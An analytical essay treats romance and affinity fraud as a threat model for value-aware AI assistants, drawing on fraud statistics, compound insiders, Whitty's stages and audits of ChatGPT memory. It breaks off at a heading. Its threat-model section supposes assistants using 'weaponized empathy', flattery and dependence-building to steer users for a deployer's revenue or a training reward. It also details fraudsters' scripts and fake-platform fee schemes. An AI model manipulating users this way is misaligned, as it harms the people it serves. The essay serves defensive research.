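# Romance fraud and affinity scams as a threat model for value-aware conversational agents

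## Romance fraud, affinity fraud and assistants that know their users' values

In romance fraud, someone feigns a romantic or close personal relationship, usually through private messages, to obtain money. Affinity fraud is investment fraud aimed at the members of a group, such as a congregation or an immigrant community, by someone who belongs to the group or pretends to. The people involved may have known each other for years. In both frauds, the fraudster knows what the target holds important, appears to hold it important too, and uses the resulting trust to take money.

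Conversational AI systems now acquire the same kind of knowledge through ordinary use. People tell them about their work, families, quarrels and plans, and many commercial systems keep some of this for later conversations. Could someone use that knowledge against the people it describes, or could the way developers build these systems have the same effect without anyone intending it? Fraud is a natural place to look for an answer because there is a long record of fraudsters exploiting such knowledge.

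### Two frauds that depend on trust

Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues (2023), in *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*, reviewed 26 empirical studies and distinguished romance fraud from other online fraud by the perpetrator's attempt to create an emotional connection or a sense of dependence. A romance fraudster may have to remain credible as a particular person to a particular victim for months, whereas the seller behind a fake web shop has to be credible only until the customer pays. Romance fraud has a forerunner in the "Spanish prisoner" swindles of the 16th century, but online dating made it easier to carry out and much wider in reach. Fifteen of the 26 studies concern victims and only eight concern offenders, and apart from work in Malaysia all the victim data come from the Global North.

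*Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes a widower identified only as Simon. After the death of his wife of 43 years, he looked for company online and almost immediately met a fraudster posing as "Emily", who took $800,000 from him over the next few months. He still had to repay $185,000 he had borrowed, and he owed tens of thousands of dollars in tax on money he had withdrawn. Another fraudster then offered, for a further payment, to connect him with the Secret Service and recover his losses. Anyone who knew that Simon was a recent widower looking for company online could largely tell what mattered to him without studying him closely.

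Some romance fraudsters steer the target into a fake investment rather than plead for help. This variant is called romance-baiting. It is also known as "pig butchering", but many researchers avoid that term as dehumanising.

Affinity fraud nearly always involves an investment. *Affinity Fraud*, a guidance page from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mentions religious denominations, ethnic and immigrant communities, workforces and the military among fraudsters' targets. Many of these frauds are Ponzi schemes. The promoter pays earlier investors with newer investors' money, so that the investment seems to succeed, and spends much of the rest. The scheme collapses when new money runs short and investors ask for theirs back. In one case, the SEC alleges that a son and father-in-law touted their faith to target church members in a $20 million offering fraud. If the allegation is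 right, shared religion gave people a reason to skip the questions they would have asked a stranger, as courtship did in Simon's case.

The two frauds differ in how much the fraudster must know about each person. A romance fraudster needs to know the individual victim, and often starts with what that person has posted online. Victims have told the FTC (the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law) that fraudsters tailored their act to people's social media profiles, and later invented a crisis or casually offered investment advice. An affinity fraudster can know less about each person, because belonging to the group already indicates what its members value.

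### How much money the frauds take

The latest full-year figures come from two US agencies that collect complaints from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts 2025 losses to "confidence/romance" fraud at $929.3 million, up 38% from $672.0 million in 2024. Losses averaged about $40,000 across the 23,159 complaints. People aged 60 and over accounted for at least 63% of the losses.

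The FTC (2026) counted more, about $1.48 billion in reported romance losses for 2025, up 22%. Its consumer alert prints "million" instead of "billion", evidently by mistake, since Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* takes that figure, for the first nine months alone, from the FTC's own database. The alert also gives a loss of $2,020 per person. This must be a median, because the roughly 11,200 people who reported losses in the third quarter lost $398 million, an average of about $35,000 each. Half of those who report a loss have therefore lost about $2,000 or less, and the larger losses make up nearly all of the total. The two agencies' figures should not be added together, because the same victim can complain to both.

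Almazora (2026), in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*, reports that Americans aged 60 and over reported $384 million in romance fraud losses to the FTC in 2025, up 17%. They were 48% more likely than younger adults to report losing money to romance fraud, but 14% less likely to report losing money to fraud overall.

The FBI's tables don't list affinity fraud separately. Its cases would fall under investment fraud, the costliest category at $8.6 billion.

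These figures include only the losses that victims reported, and the true totals are certainly larger. Few victims complain. The FTC cites a 2021 paper in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud had reported it to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. Shame keeps some of them quiet. Simon withheld his full name because he is too ashamed to tell most of his family, according to Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), and many of the nearly 60 victims whom Mendoza and colleagues interviewed had faced ridicule and stigma from friends and relatives.

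Other victims do not know there is anything to report. In 2025 the FBI notified 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded. The share among all victims is probably lower, since the bureau was trying to reach people before they lost more. Even so, if people in the middle of a fraud so often cannot tell, user complaints would be a poor way to detect an assistant that exploited its users.

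Counting rules distort the romance total as well. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so a romance scam that ended on a fake trading platform may well be counted as investment fraud. The romance category also includes "grandparent" frauds, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, and these inflate the total. The FTC collected no reports during the 2025 government shutdown.

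Reported losses understate actual fraud losses, but it is unclear by how much, because estimates that adjust for underreporting depend heavily on their assumptions. Older adults reported losing about $2.4 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2024, while the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) estimates their actual losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. For 2025, the upper estimate is $119.5 billion, compared with about $3 billion reported.

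### Knowing a person's values and serving that person

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes values as goals that hold across situations and guide a person's life. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) adopt this account in *AI and My Values* and distinguish values from beliefs, which concern what a person thinks is true, and preferences, which concern what a person picks over something else. A woman may value looking after her family, believe that her pension is safe, and prefer one bank to another. The value is the most useful of these for a fraudster to know, because a value she reveals while talking about a sick parent still holds when the subject changes to savings.

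The distinction also helps explain how these frauds work. They mostly give victims false beliefs rather than change their values, so a victim can be ruined by acting on their own values at every step. Simon really wanted companionship, and he falsely believed that Emily existed. A church member who invests with a fellow believer may be acting out of sincere loyalty but be wrong about where the money goes.

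A value-aware agent is a conversational AI system that infers a user's values and adapts to them. Its record of those values is called a value profile, and its memory is the information it keeps and reuses across conversations. To study how people react to such a system, Yun and colleagues had 20 participants text a chatbot over a month, averaging about 159 human-written exchanges each. In a two-hour interview, each participant then judged how well an AI system could extract values from the chats, answer questions as the participant would, and explain its reasoning. Thirteen of the 20 were convinced afterward that AI can understand human values, although the system's inferences matched their own questionnaire answers only moderately well. The study was small and measured perceptions, but it suggests that users may feel understood even when a system's profile of them is not very accurate.

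That result led Yun and colleagues to warn of "weaponized empathy", their term for a design pattern that may arise when an agent is value-aware but welfare-misaligned, meaning that its behaviour serves something other than the user's interests. Weaponized empathy consists of caring, understanding replies that a person or training process has optimised to steer the user or extract information. The study tested whether people felt that a chatbot understood their values. It did not try to exploit them.

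A system can mirror a person's values and still act against that person's interests. A retired man who prizes his independence might ask an assistant whether he should let his daughter look over his bank statements. An assistant that served him might answer that having her check them now is a good way to stay independent later. One that served somebody else might answer that he has run his own affairs for fifty years and need not explain himself to anyone. Both replies fit his values and sound warm, and little in the conversation would help him tell them apart.

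An agent can mirror a user's values without respecting them. Mirroring only requires that the agent's words fit the user's profile, and words that fit can be used to help him or to defraud him. An agent that respected his values would never harm him, since he presumably also values keeping his savings.

### Who might exploit an assistant's knowledge

Security engineers describe such dangers in a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, what they know, what they can do and what they gain. This is useful because a defence that stops one kind of attacker may not stop another. For value-aware agents, three cases cover most of these dangers.

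| | Criminal case | Deployer case | Training case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | A fraudster or fraud organisation that runs an agent | The company or person that configures an agent and puts it in front of users, and whose revenue conflicts with their interests | No one in particular: training rewarded exploitation that nobody intended |
| **Knowledge** | Public profiles, and what the target reveals in conversation | Conversation history, memory, account and payment data | The current conversation and any memory available to the assistant |
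| **Powers** | False identities, fake investment platforms, many conversations at once | Control of the agent's instructions, defaults and recommendations | The content and tone of replies, and any tools connected to the assistant |
| **Gain** | Direct payments from victims | Subscriptions, sales, commissions, advertising, time spent | A higher score in training, from which no person need profit |

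The criminal case is the closest to existing fraud. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the operations, and an agent could do much of that work. The bureau says fraudsters already use AI to write scripts, create profiles and hold thousands of conversations that look different to each target. In 2025, 626 confidence/romance complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $19.0 million, or about 2% of the category's total. These figures are a minimum, because victims can only mention AI if they notice it.

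When the threat is the deployer rather than a scammer using a false identity, the user knows the company's name, came to it willingly and may be getting something useful from the service. The company's interests conflict with the user's at particular moments, such as when the user thinks of cancelling, when a cheaper product would do, or when the best advice is to close the app and ring a friend. A deployer starts with trust that a criminal would have to earn, and often with far more information. It also has an address, so regulators and courts can reach it more easily than they can reach a fraud ring abroad.

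The training case fits the format awkwardly because no one in it has a motive, and "gain" means only that a behaviour raised a score. Developers train assistants partly by rewarding replies that score well, for example in users' ratings. If people rate flattering replies higher, training will strengthen flattery. A mild form of this problem is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The harm to a user could still resemble the harm a scheming company would do.

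Real systems will sometimes fit more than one of these cases. A company might train its assistant to increase subscription renewals without asking what kinds of reply produce them. This is the training case at first, but it becomes the deployer case once someone at the company sees which replies are being rewarded and keeps using renewals as the measure.

Evidence can settle which steps of the frauds appear in each of these cases. The steps include learning what a person values, mirroring it, building dependence, keeping outsiders away and asking for money. A reasonable starting assumption is that a step will appear where it is needed, possible and rewarded. The criminal case should then show nearly all the steps, including keeping outsiders away. In the impostor frauds that Almazora describes, some callers coach victims on what to tell bank employees. The deployer case should show mirroring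 and dependence, with many modest payments instead of a single ruinous one, and little use of false identities, which would bring legal risk for small return. The training case should show mirroring and perhaps dependence, but no requests for money unless the reward somehow rises with spending.

Researchers can test these predictions by running the same assistant with and without a value profile, or with and without instructions to pursue revenue at the user's expense, and counting how often each step occurs. If an assistant trained on user approval flatters people and discourages outside advice no more often than one not trained that way, even when it has a detailed profile, then the frauds would be a poor guide to manipulation that arises from training, even if they described criminal use well.

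## How fraudsters and assistants learn what a person values

A fraudster has to ask what a person values, or pick people whose values are easy to guess, whereas an assistant's users mostly volunteer this information while trying to get something else done.

### What fraud workers have to find out

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account from inside the frauds. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 held higher positions such as team leader, compound manager or money launderer. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and for safety took notes instead of recording the interviews. The accounts describe large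 compounds, and a fraudster working alone may do things differently.

Workers first contacted people in bulk, through dating profiles, social media or messages that appeared to have been sent to the wrong number. A Malaysian survivor of a compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, said that workers then had to use the first few conversations to obtain what the managers called "key information": the person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether to continue with that person.

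None of these eight items is a value in Schwartz's sense, but several point towards values. A woman who describes her family and her week usually reveals whom she looks after, what she would be least willing to give up, and when she is alone. Most of the eight are things new acquaintances tell each other anyway, which is presumably why targets share them without alarm.

The answers also help the team select targets. Building trust takes weeks or months of frequent messages, so the operations concentrate on people who seem worth the effort. Workers estimate wealth from a target's occupation, lifestyle and assets, and susceptibility from loneliness, eagerness for connection, quick replies and a lack of scepticism. They drop people who have little money, seldom answer, keep raising doubts or fail to warm to them. The people who remain very often want company, which a fraudster can appear to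 offer.

A survivor from Myawaddy said the training covered how to give targets "emotional value", roughly the comfort and attention a person gets from a conversation. It also covered the Enneagram, a popular personality test that sorts people into nine types, each with its own typical fear and motive. The scientific evidence for the Enneagram is mixed, but a crude scheme may be good enough here because it gives an inexperienced worker a first guess at what a target wants to hear. The target's replies soon show whether the guess was right.

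### Questioning targets by telephone

The *Investor Fraud Study Final Report* (2006) drew on about 650 undercover tapes of fraudsters at work. Law enforcement agencies had taken over the telephone lines of older fraud victims who were receiving many calls from fraudsters, and investigators answered in the victims' place. The tapes let researchers hear what fraudsters actually said, whereas interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. The social psychologist Anthony Pratkanis led the research for the NASD Investor Education Foundation, which belonged to the body that then regulated US securities dealers. His team included Doug Shadel of AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

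The team coded 128 full-length transcripts covering seven kinds of fraud, including fake investments, coins, lotteries, travel offers and "recovery" services that promise to get earlier losses back. They found 1,103 uses of influence tactics, an average of 8.6 per transcript. One tactic, which they called profiling, is extensive questioning to find a target's "psychological hot buttons". They coded it 52 times, so it appeared in at most 41% of the transcripts, and it ranked tenth of 13 tactics by frequency. The most common tactic, dangling the prospect of riches, came up 248 times.

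These counts probably understate how much profiling matters in investment fraud, because they don't include how long each instance lasted. Investment fraudsters tended to speak to a target several times, and much of the talk was about the target's personal life and had little to do with the product. Lottery fraudsters did less profiling and concentrated on the prize because, according to the report, a lottery fraudster who has chosen the right people doesn't need to discuss much else with them. Affinity fraudsters use a similar shortcut when they choose a congregation.

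One fraudster told the researchers that he began every call with one woman by praying with her for 15 minutes. He had learned in earlier conversations that she was deeply religious and left all her decisions to God, and he used this against her. The transcripts also contain many cases of sellers using something the target had said in a previous call.

The people answering the calls were investigators playing a part, so the tapes can show what fraudsters ask but not whether a real victim's answers would have brought in more money. Such questioning is also not a reliable sign of fraud. According to the NASD Investor Education Foundation, an honest broker also needs personal facts to serve a client well, and most of the tactics on the tapes are common in lawful selling.

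### Inferring values from a month of chat

In Yun and colleagues' study, 20 participants chatted with "Day", a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed it to talk like a good friend and bring up new topics, without mentioning values, and no one asked the participants about their values during the chats. Participants had to complete eight sessions of at least five minutes each. On average they spent 3.3 hours, about five times the minimum, and covered 110 topics, from games and holidays to burnout and guilt over unfinished work.

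Each participant also filled in a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. It has 57 items, three for each of 19 values such as achievement, tradition, personal security and care for close friends and family. Each item describes what is important to some person, and the participant rates how similar they are to that person, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). An AI system then predicted the participant's answers using only the chats, and gave a reason for each prediction.

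Its predictions matched the participants' own ratings exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. After Yun and colleagues combined the items into values, the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the participants' own was about 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The 63.6% is less impressive than it looks, because two people answering at random on a six-point scale would land within one point of each other 44% of the time. A system can also score well by predicting what most people say. On the value of forming one's own ideas, the predictions came within one point 74.6% of the time, yet weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.01. This is probably because nearly all the participants rated this value highly and the system predicted that they would, without being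 able to tell who rated it higher than whom. Kappa averaged about 0.25 across the 19 values and was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

Some of the lowest scores were for values that matter in fraud. Kappa was 0.11 for wealth, which a seller of fake investments would want to know about, and 0.15 for tradition, which includes respect for religious customs and would interest an affinity fraudster. But the participants were all in their twenties, came from the researchers' own networks, and may have said little about either subject. An older churchgoer would probably give a system more evidence.

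Individual errors help explain these scores. One man rated the security and stability of his country at 5, but the system gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. Another rated caring for nature at 6, and the system also gave it a 2, although he thought his talk of meditation should have been a clue. In both cases the system treated silence as indifference. It could also read too much into small details. It took one man's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he did not care about being wealthy. It gave a woman who had described herself as embarrassed to exist a 6 for wanting never to be shamed, with a stated confidence of 95%. She had given herself a 3 because she doesn't much care what other people think of her.

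The system also tended to overestimate how much participants valued autonomy and underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect this slant comes from the model's training data. If they are right, a longer conversation would not necessarily correct it.

Participants then compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their questionnaire and one from the AI system. Five of the 20 thought the AI's chart represented them better. One of the five realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another said that Korean respondents like her tend to choose answers in the middle, and that the AI's more extreme ratings were more accurate. Self-report is therefore an imperfect standard, because some of the AI's apparent mistakes were errors in the questionnaire answers.

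A rough profile was enough for a fairly convincing imitation. The researchers had AI personas answer personal questions as each participant might, and participants rated the answers for likeness on a scale of 1 to 6 without knowing how each persona had been made. The persona based on the participant's chats averaged 4.83. One based only on their 19 questionnaire scores averaged 4.62, and one with randomly chosen values averaged 3.70, partly because its answers were pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone. Only a persona designed to be the participant's opposite scored poorly, at 2.27.

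Some participants changed their view of themselves after reading the AI's reasons. The man who had rated his country's security at 5 agreed with the AI's explanation that he didn't really think about it. Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. Other changes were harmless, as when people saw they had misunderstood a question. One woman, who had rated caring for nature at 5 and received a 2 from the AI, decided the gap was fair because she cared about nature but did little for it.

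A user's agreement is therefore weak evidence that a profile is right. The profile may include something the user had missed, or the system may have persuaded the user to accept it. A mistaken profile could become more accurate over time because the person it describes has come to believe it. The study had no follow-up to show whether any of these changes lasted.

### What ChatGPT has stored about its users

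Day's users knew they were taking part in research, but two later audits examined what ChatGPT had stored about people who were using it for their own purposes. In both, users downloaded their ChatGPT history, which at the time included its memory entries, and donated it to the researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 entries from 80 regular users, nearly all in the United States and Europe. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

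ChatGPT saved almost all the entries without being asked. Dash and colleagues found an explicit request behind only 4% of entries, and Zaman and Hoque found one behind 4.6%. Both teams identified requests by searching the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", so they will have missed some that were phrased differently, but they would need to have missed a great many to change the result.

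About half of the entries (52%) in the audit by Dash and colleagues revealed something about the user's state of mind. Of these, 73% recorded a desire, which includes preferences, wishes and goals, while only 14% recorded an emotion. Most desires are narrower than values, and the audit did not measure values separately. Still, a person's lasting goals are a good guide to what they consider important, and ChatGPT stored these far more often than passing moods. Some entries contained details that would be useful to a fraudster. One noted a user's fear of failure in career decisions, and another recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family and wanted more companionship.

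Dash and colleagues also classed 28% of the entries as containing personal data under European law, most often names and details of the user's economic, social or cultural identity. Another category, sensitive data such as health or religion, appeared in 7%, although OpenAI's policy was not to store such information unless the user asked.

Zaman and Hoque report a much higher figure for health, 41% of entries, but it is probably too high. In 62% of those entries, the health information was only an age, gender or occupation that the user had given as background. The AI model that classified the entries also gave 82% of all entries the lowest risk score, which was meant for entries without personal health data. That would put the share at about 18%. More worryingly, ChatGPT could turn a temporary complaint into a lasting description, so that a question about a cough became a record of a user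 with a persistent cough.

Most entries reflected what users had written. Dash and colleagues used an AI model to compare the entries with each user's history. The model classified 77% as restating or paraphrasing the user's words and another 14% as following logically from them. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, though some of these may have come from uploaded files that the model had no access to. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana.

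Together with Yun and colleagues' results, this suggests that assistants are better at recording what people say than at working out how much it matters to them. This is not very reassuring, because nearly everything on the compounds' list of key information is something people say outright.

ChatGPT's memory has changed since these users donated their data. In 2026 OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a system that builds a picture of the user from many conversations. OpenAI says an early version was already running alongside saved memories in 2025, so the auditors may not have seen everything ChatGPT could draw on. Users can now read and edit a summary of what the system has gathered, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. But Zaman and Hoque note that, as of September 2026, the system hides individual entries by default and data exports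 no longer seem to include them. If so, outside researchers cannot repeat either audit on the current system in the same way.

### One person, two profiles

Doreen Pike, an invented person, is a 66-year-old retired school bookkeeper in Ohio. Her husband died two years ago. She owns her house, has about $210,000 in savings, sings in a Methodist choir and helps with her grandson's college costs. She cares most about her family, her church and not becoming a burden to her son.

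A worker in a scam compound sends a woman a message that seems meant for somebody else, and she answers out of politeness. Over four days of chat about gardens and grandchildren, she mentions nearly everything the worker is supposed to find out. The worker's team decides to continue because she lives alone, has paid off her house and replies within minutes. Choir photographs on her public profile show which church she attends. If she had answered only twice a week and asked early on for a video call, the team would probably have dropped her.

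Doreen also uses an assistant, at first to tidy up the choir's newsletter. Over eight months she asks it to explain a pension letter, compare colleges' financial aid offers and suggest how to tell her son that she doesn't want to move in with him. Without being asked, it saves that she helps pay her grandson's tuition, wants to stay in her own home and finds Sunday afternoons lonely. A system that rated her values from these chats would probably be right about how much she values her family. But it could well give tradition a low score, because she takes questions of faith to her minister and has mentioned the choir only when asking for help with the newsletter's formatting.

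The fraudster knows about Doreen's religion, which the assistant has largely missed. Doreen has talked to the assistant about her son, a subject she might not raise with a new acquaintance for weeks.

Fraudsters need a lot of labour to build a profile of a target. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and building trust. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying to run AI models through a developer's interface. The assistant gets its information while doing work that Doreen wanted done anyway, and further analysis takes little time. Yun and colleagues' system needed at most about 20 minutes to predict a person's answers to the whole questionnaire.

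Because of that difference, an assistant can build a profile of anyone who uses it, while a scam compound gives up on people with little money. A company that wanted small sums from many users would therefore know a lot about people whom fraudsters leave alone.

Doreen did not give informed consent in either case. She chose to talk to the worker, but only because she believed in a person who didn't exist. She knew she was using an assistant and had accepted its terms, but she made no decision about the individual entries. She may not have known about them, since Zaman and Hoque found in their trials that ChatGPT did not always show a notice when it saved something. People may also feel differently about a profile depending on who holds it. In Yun and colleagues' study, 70% of participants were not uneasy about seeing an AI analyse their conversations, but 85% were concerned about companies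 creating value profiles. Both of Doreen's profiles also include her son and grandson, and no one asked for their consent.

Nobody seems to have measured how accurate fraudsters' profiles are. They may not need to be very accurate, because a fraudster can watch how Doreen responds, back away from a wrong guess and move on to someone else if she loses interest. An assistant's mistakes could last longer. If it wrongly treats her as indifferent to tradition, it may give her slightly worse advice for months without anyone noticing. It is less clear how much a detailed profile would help someone exploit her. In a week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, an AI agent earned more trust from strangers than human operators did, so a long history may not be essential.

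Doreen will never see the fraudster's notes, though the fraudster's managers can. Her messages may also end up in ChatGPT, since insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers routinely pasted targets' messages into it to draft replies. She can read and correct her own assistant's summary, and she is the person most likely to notice that it leaves out her church. But she can't see from the summary how the company uses the information. The entry about staying in her own home would look the same whether it led the assistant to suggest a free safety check or an overpriced alarm contract.

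## How a romance fraud moves from first contact to repeated payment

A fraudster who knows what a target values still has to turn that knowledge into payments. Researchers divide this process into stages in different ways, most often using the Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model. In a paper of the same name, Whitty (2013) derived the model from interviews with 20 people, which typically lasted three to five hours. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000, and the other four had believed in a fraudster's invented persona but never paid.

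### Whitty's seven stages

The model begins with a target who hopes to find an ideal partner, before the fraudster has done anything. All 20 interviewees had this hope, and one wanted a romance like those in Mills and Boon novels. In the second stage, the target finds a profile that seems to match this ideal. The fraudster has stolen the photographs and chosen details that suit common preferences. Women often saw a widowed officer or businessman with a child, and heterosexual men saw a young woman who was a student or in a low-paid job such as nursing. Most approaches probably fail at this stage because people ignore strangers, but the interviews cannot show this, since everyone Whitty spoke to had taken the profile seriously.

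The third stage is grooming, a term Whitty takes from research on child sexual abuse. The fraudster writes every day and encourages the target to confide. People who find each other on dating sites usually try to meet within weeks, but claiming to live abroad gives the fraudster a reason not to. Targets described feeling euphoric, and many revealed things they had never told a partner. According to Whitty, this stage determines who will pay. One man broke off contact with a fraudster who asked for money after two weeks, but still believed in another, supposedly living in Romania, who had waited more than a year before asking.

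In the fourth stage, the "sting", the fraudster asks for money, either starting with a small sum or inventing a crisis. A woman whom Whitty calls Fiona had told a fraudster about her dream of living in France and how much money she had. He said he would marry her and put in the same amount. After about a month he sent a drawn-out plea for help, and she lost more than £90,000 over a weekend. If a target refuses, the fraudster goes back to grooming. Pressure can drive a target away. A man called Mark began asking questions and left when the fraudster became aggressive and accused him of not caring.

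In the fifth stage, the fraudster keeps asking for money. If the victim has refused, the fraudster may ask for a very large sum and then a moderate one, which seems reasonable by comparison. One man who could not afford a £2,000 airfare paid half of it. The payments stop when victims run out of money, leave or learn the truth. Most victims learned it from the police. In the sixth stage, which occurred in a few cases, the fraudster persuaded a victim with no money left to undress on camera and sometimes used the recording for blackmail. In the seventh stage, the same fraudster or a new one defrauds the victim again.

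*Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (Whitty, 2015) sets out an earlier, five-stage version of the model that ends when the victim discovers the fraud. The later model continues past discovery and remains influential. For example, *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o sorts messages into Whitty's stages, although the paper's list of stages includes the ideal profile twice and omits sexual abuse.

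### Where the models disagree

Three later models draw on different evidence. Gressel and colleagues based theirs mainly on the interviews with compound workers. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) combines 50 earlier studies into a crime script, which sets out the steps in a crime and the ways offenders can vary them. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) analyses 26 leaked manuals that train workers in romance-baiting.

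| Model | Evidence | Stages | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitty | Interviews with 20 people | Hope of an ideal partner, ideal profile, grooming, sting, continuation, sexual abuse, re-victimisation | Mostly fixed, but a refusal leads back to grooming |
| Gressel and colleagues | Interviews with 145 insiders and 5 victims | Hook (contact), line (trust), sinker (money) | Fixed, with a handover to senior staff before the sinker |
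| Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan | 50 earlier studies | Preparation, target selection, first contact, private channel, grooming, sting, payment, squeeze, aftermath | Flexible: fraudsters skip, repeat and return to steps |
| Asyalı and colleagues | 26 training manuals | Hunting, raising, killing (the trade's own terms) | Fixed, with choices inside each stage |

All four include contact, trust-building and taking money, and Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan found the same core in most of the ten earlier models they compared. The number of stages means little. *Tainted Love* (2023), a review of romance fraud research, describes three stages in a study by Shaari and colleagues, while Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan count as many as 16 steps in what appears to be the same study.

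The models differ more over where the fraud begins and ends. Whitty's model starts with the target's hopes, while the crime script starts with the fraudster's training and false documents. The hook, line and sinker model stops when the victim runs out of money or drops out, so it doesn't cover a fraudster who comes back. Researchers also disagree about sexual blackmail. Whitty treats it as a full stage, but another researcher left it out of their model because they found no evidence of it.

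The sharpest disagreement is about whether the stages follow a fixed order. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan criticise most earlier models, including Whitty's, for assuming that they do. The criticism is only partly fair to Whitty's model, in which fraudsters return to grooming after a refusal and often skip the sexual stage. The manuals support a stricter order, but a training manual has to put its lessons in some order, and it doesn't record what happened when a target failed to cooperate. The manuals also include changes of plan, such as talking about family and showing concern for the target's children if the target doesn't want romance. The way the compounds are organised also contributes to the order, because low-level workers must hand over a target once they have won the person's trust.

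The flexible account is better supported because it draws on many more cases and the other models contain exceptions to their own sequences. Some trust nearly always comes before a large payment, but few other steps seem necessary. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan describe the invented persona and profile as almost universal, while fraudsters can do without gifts, video calls or forged documents. An AI agent could therefore cause similar harm without following the whole sequence.

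### Becoming the right person

The manuals call building a persona "packaging". They tell workers to make the persona single, divorced or widowed depending on the target's age and circumstances, to suggest wealth through anecdotes instead of naming a salary, and to avoid photographs of someone who looks too handsome. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues about playing a woman in the beauty industry, a job chosen because most men would not ask much about it.

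The persona does not have to suit the target at first, because the fraudster can replace weak details with better ones as the target talks. Lazarus and colleagues summarise a study of 37 fake dating profiles that were detailed enough to attract someone but vague enough for the fraudster to change the story later.

Fraudsters mirror a target's hopes as well as their hobbies. One manual tells workers that the "customer's dream is our dream" and that, if the target hopes to buy a Honda, they should suggest buying a Mercedes or a Porsche together. This turns something the target already wants into a more expensive goal that the couple can reach only by making money. The fraudster who offered to match Fiona's money for a life in France used her hopes in much the same way.

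The manuals also set the pace at which people confide in each other. According to social penetration theory, people become close by exchanging increasingly personal information. One manual uses the theory's usual image of peeling away the layers of an onion. A worker might first ask about a photograph of a meal and later describe an invented heartbreak, which invites sympathy and a confidence in return.

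Victims told Whitty that, looking back, they had disclosed more than the fraudster had, though many had found the conversations therapeutic at the time.

Daily contact then makes the relationship a habit. A woman whom Whitty calls Judy received an email every morning and chatted for about two hours every night. She said she felt "completely addicted" and worried whenever a message was late. Victims also described rereading messages again and again. Whitty connects this with the theory that online relationships can become "hyperpersonal", or closer than relationships in person, because the sender shows only what is attractive and the receiver idealises the rest.

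Fraudsters tend to propose moving from the dating site to email or a messaging app within the first week or two, and may say this is for privacy. The move takes the conversation away from the site's moderators and reporting tools. *Mapping Romance Fraud Research*, a review of 41 papers, reports that many victims later recognised it as a way of isolating them and avoiding detection.

### From a small gift to an invented fee

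The fraudster may first ask for perfume or a mobile phone. This tests whether the target will pay, and it may also make the next payment easier to obtain. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. People who have agreed to something small are more likely to agree to something larger because they want to be consistent. A refusal does the fraudster little harm. When one woman hesitated to send gifts, the fraudster sent her red roses, and she agreed to later requests. Another woman, Ann, received flowers, chocolates and a teddy bear, which convinced a sceptical friend that the man was genuine. Ann then started sending money.

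Larger requests often come as a chain in which each payment creates the need for another. Some women believed an American soldier in Iraq was sending his belongings to Britain before moving there to marry them. A supposed diplomat told them the seals on his bags were about to expire and they had to pay to renew them. After they paid, they were told customs had found money and gold in the bags, which led to further charges. Lazarus and colleagues point out that this resembles advance-fee fraud, in which victims pay small sums to release a larger one. They criticise Whitty's model for making little use of earlier work on that fraud, much of it by West African scholars.

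Romance-baiting uses a balance on a screen in place of the gold. A copy of a trading site, with its source code, costs a little over $200, according to one trafficking survivor. The worker presents investing as a skill the target can learn and arranges small gains the target can withdraw. The manuals recommend mixing controlled wins and losses so that people feel capable, and stressing that the decisions are the target's own.

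Suppose that Doreen Pike, the invented retired bookkeeper, deposits $1,000 on such a site. A week later her balance is $1,180. She withdraws it, and the money reaches her bank. The test has cost the fraudsters $180. She then deposits $40,000, which appears to grow to $61,000. When she tries to withdraw it, "customer service" asks her to pay a 15% tax of $9,150 first. If the balance were real, paying $9,150 to receive $61,000 would be sensible. A real tax could come out of the balance, but the fraudsters need her to send new money because the balance doesn't exist. If she pays, they can freeze the account and ask for another fee.

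The withdrawal is persuasive because a careful person would check that money can come out before putting more in. Doreen's withdrawal succeeded, but this shows only that the fraudsters were willing to return $1,180 that day.

### Why victims keep paying

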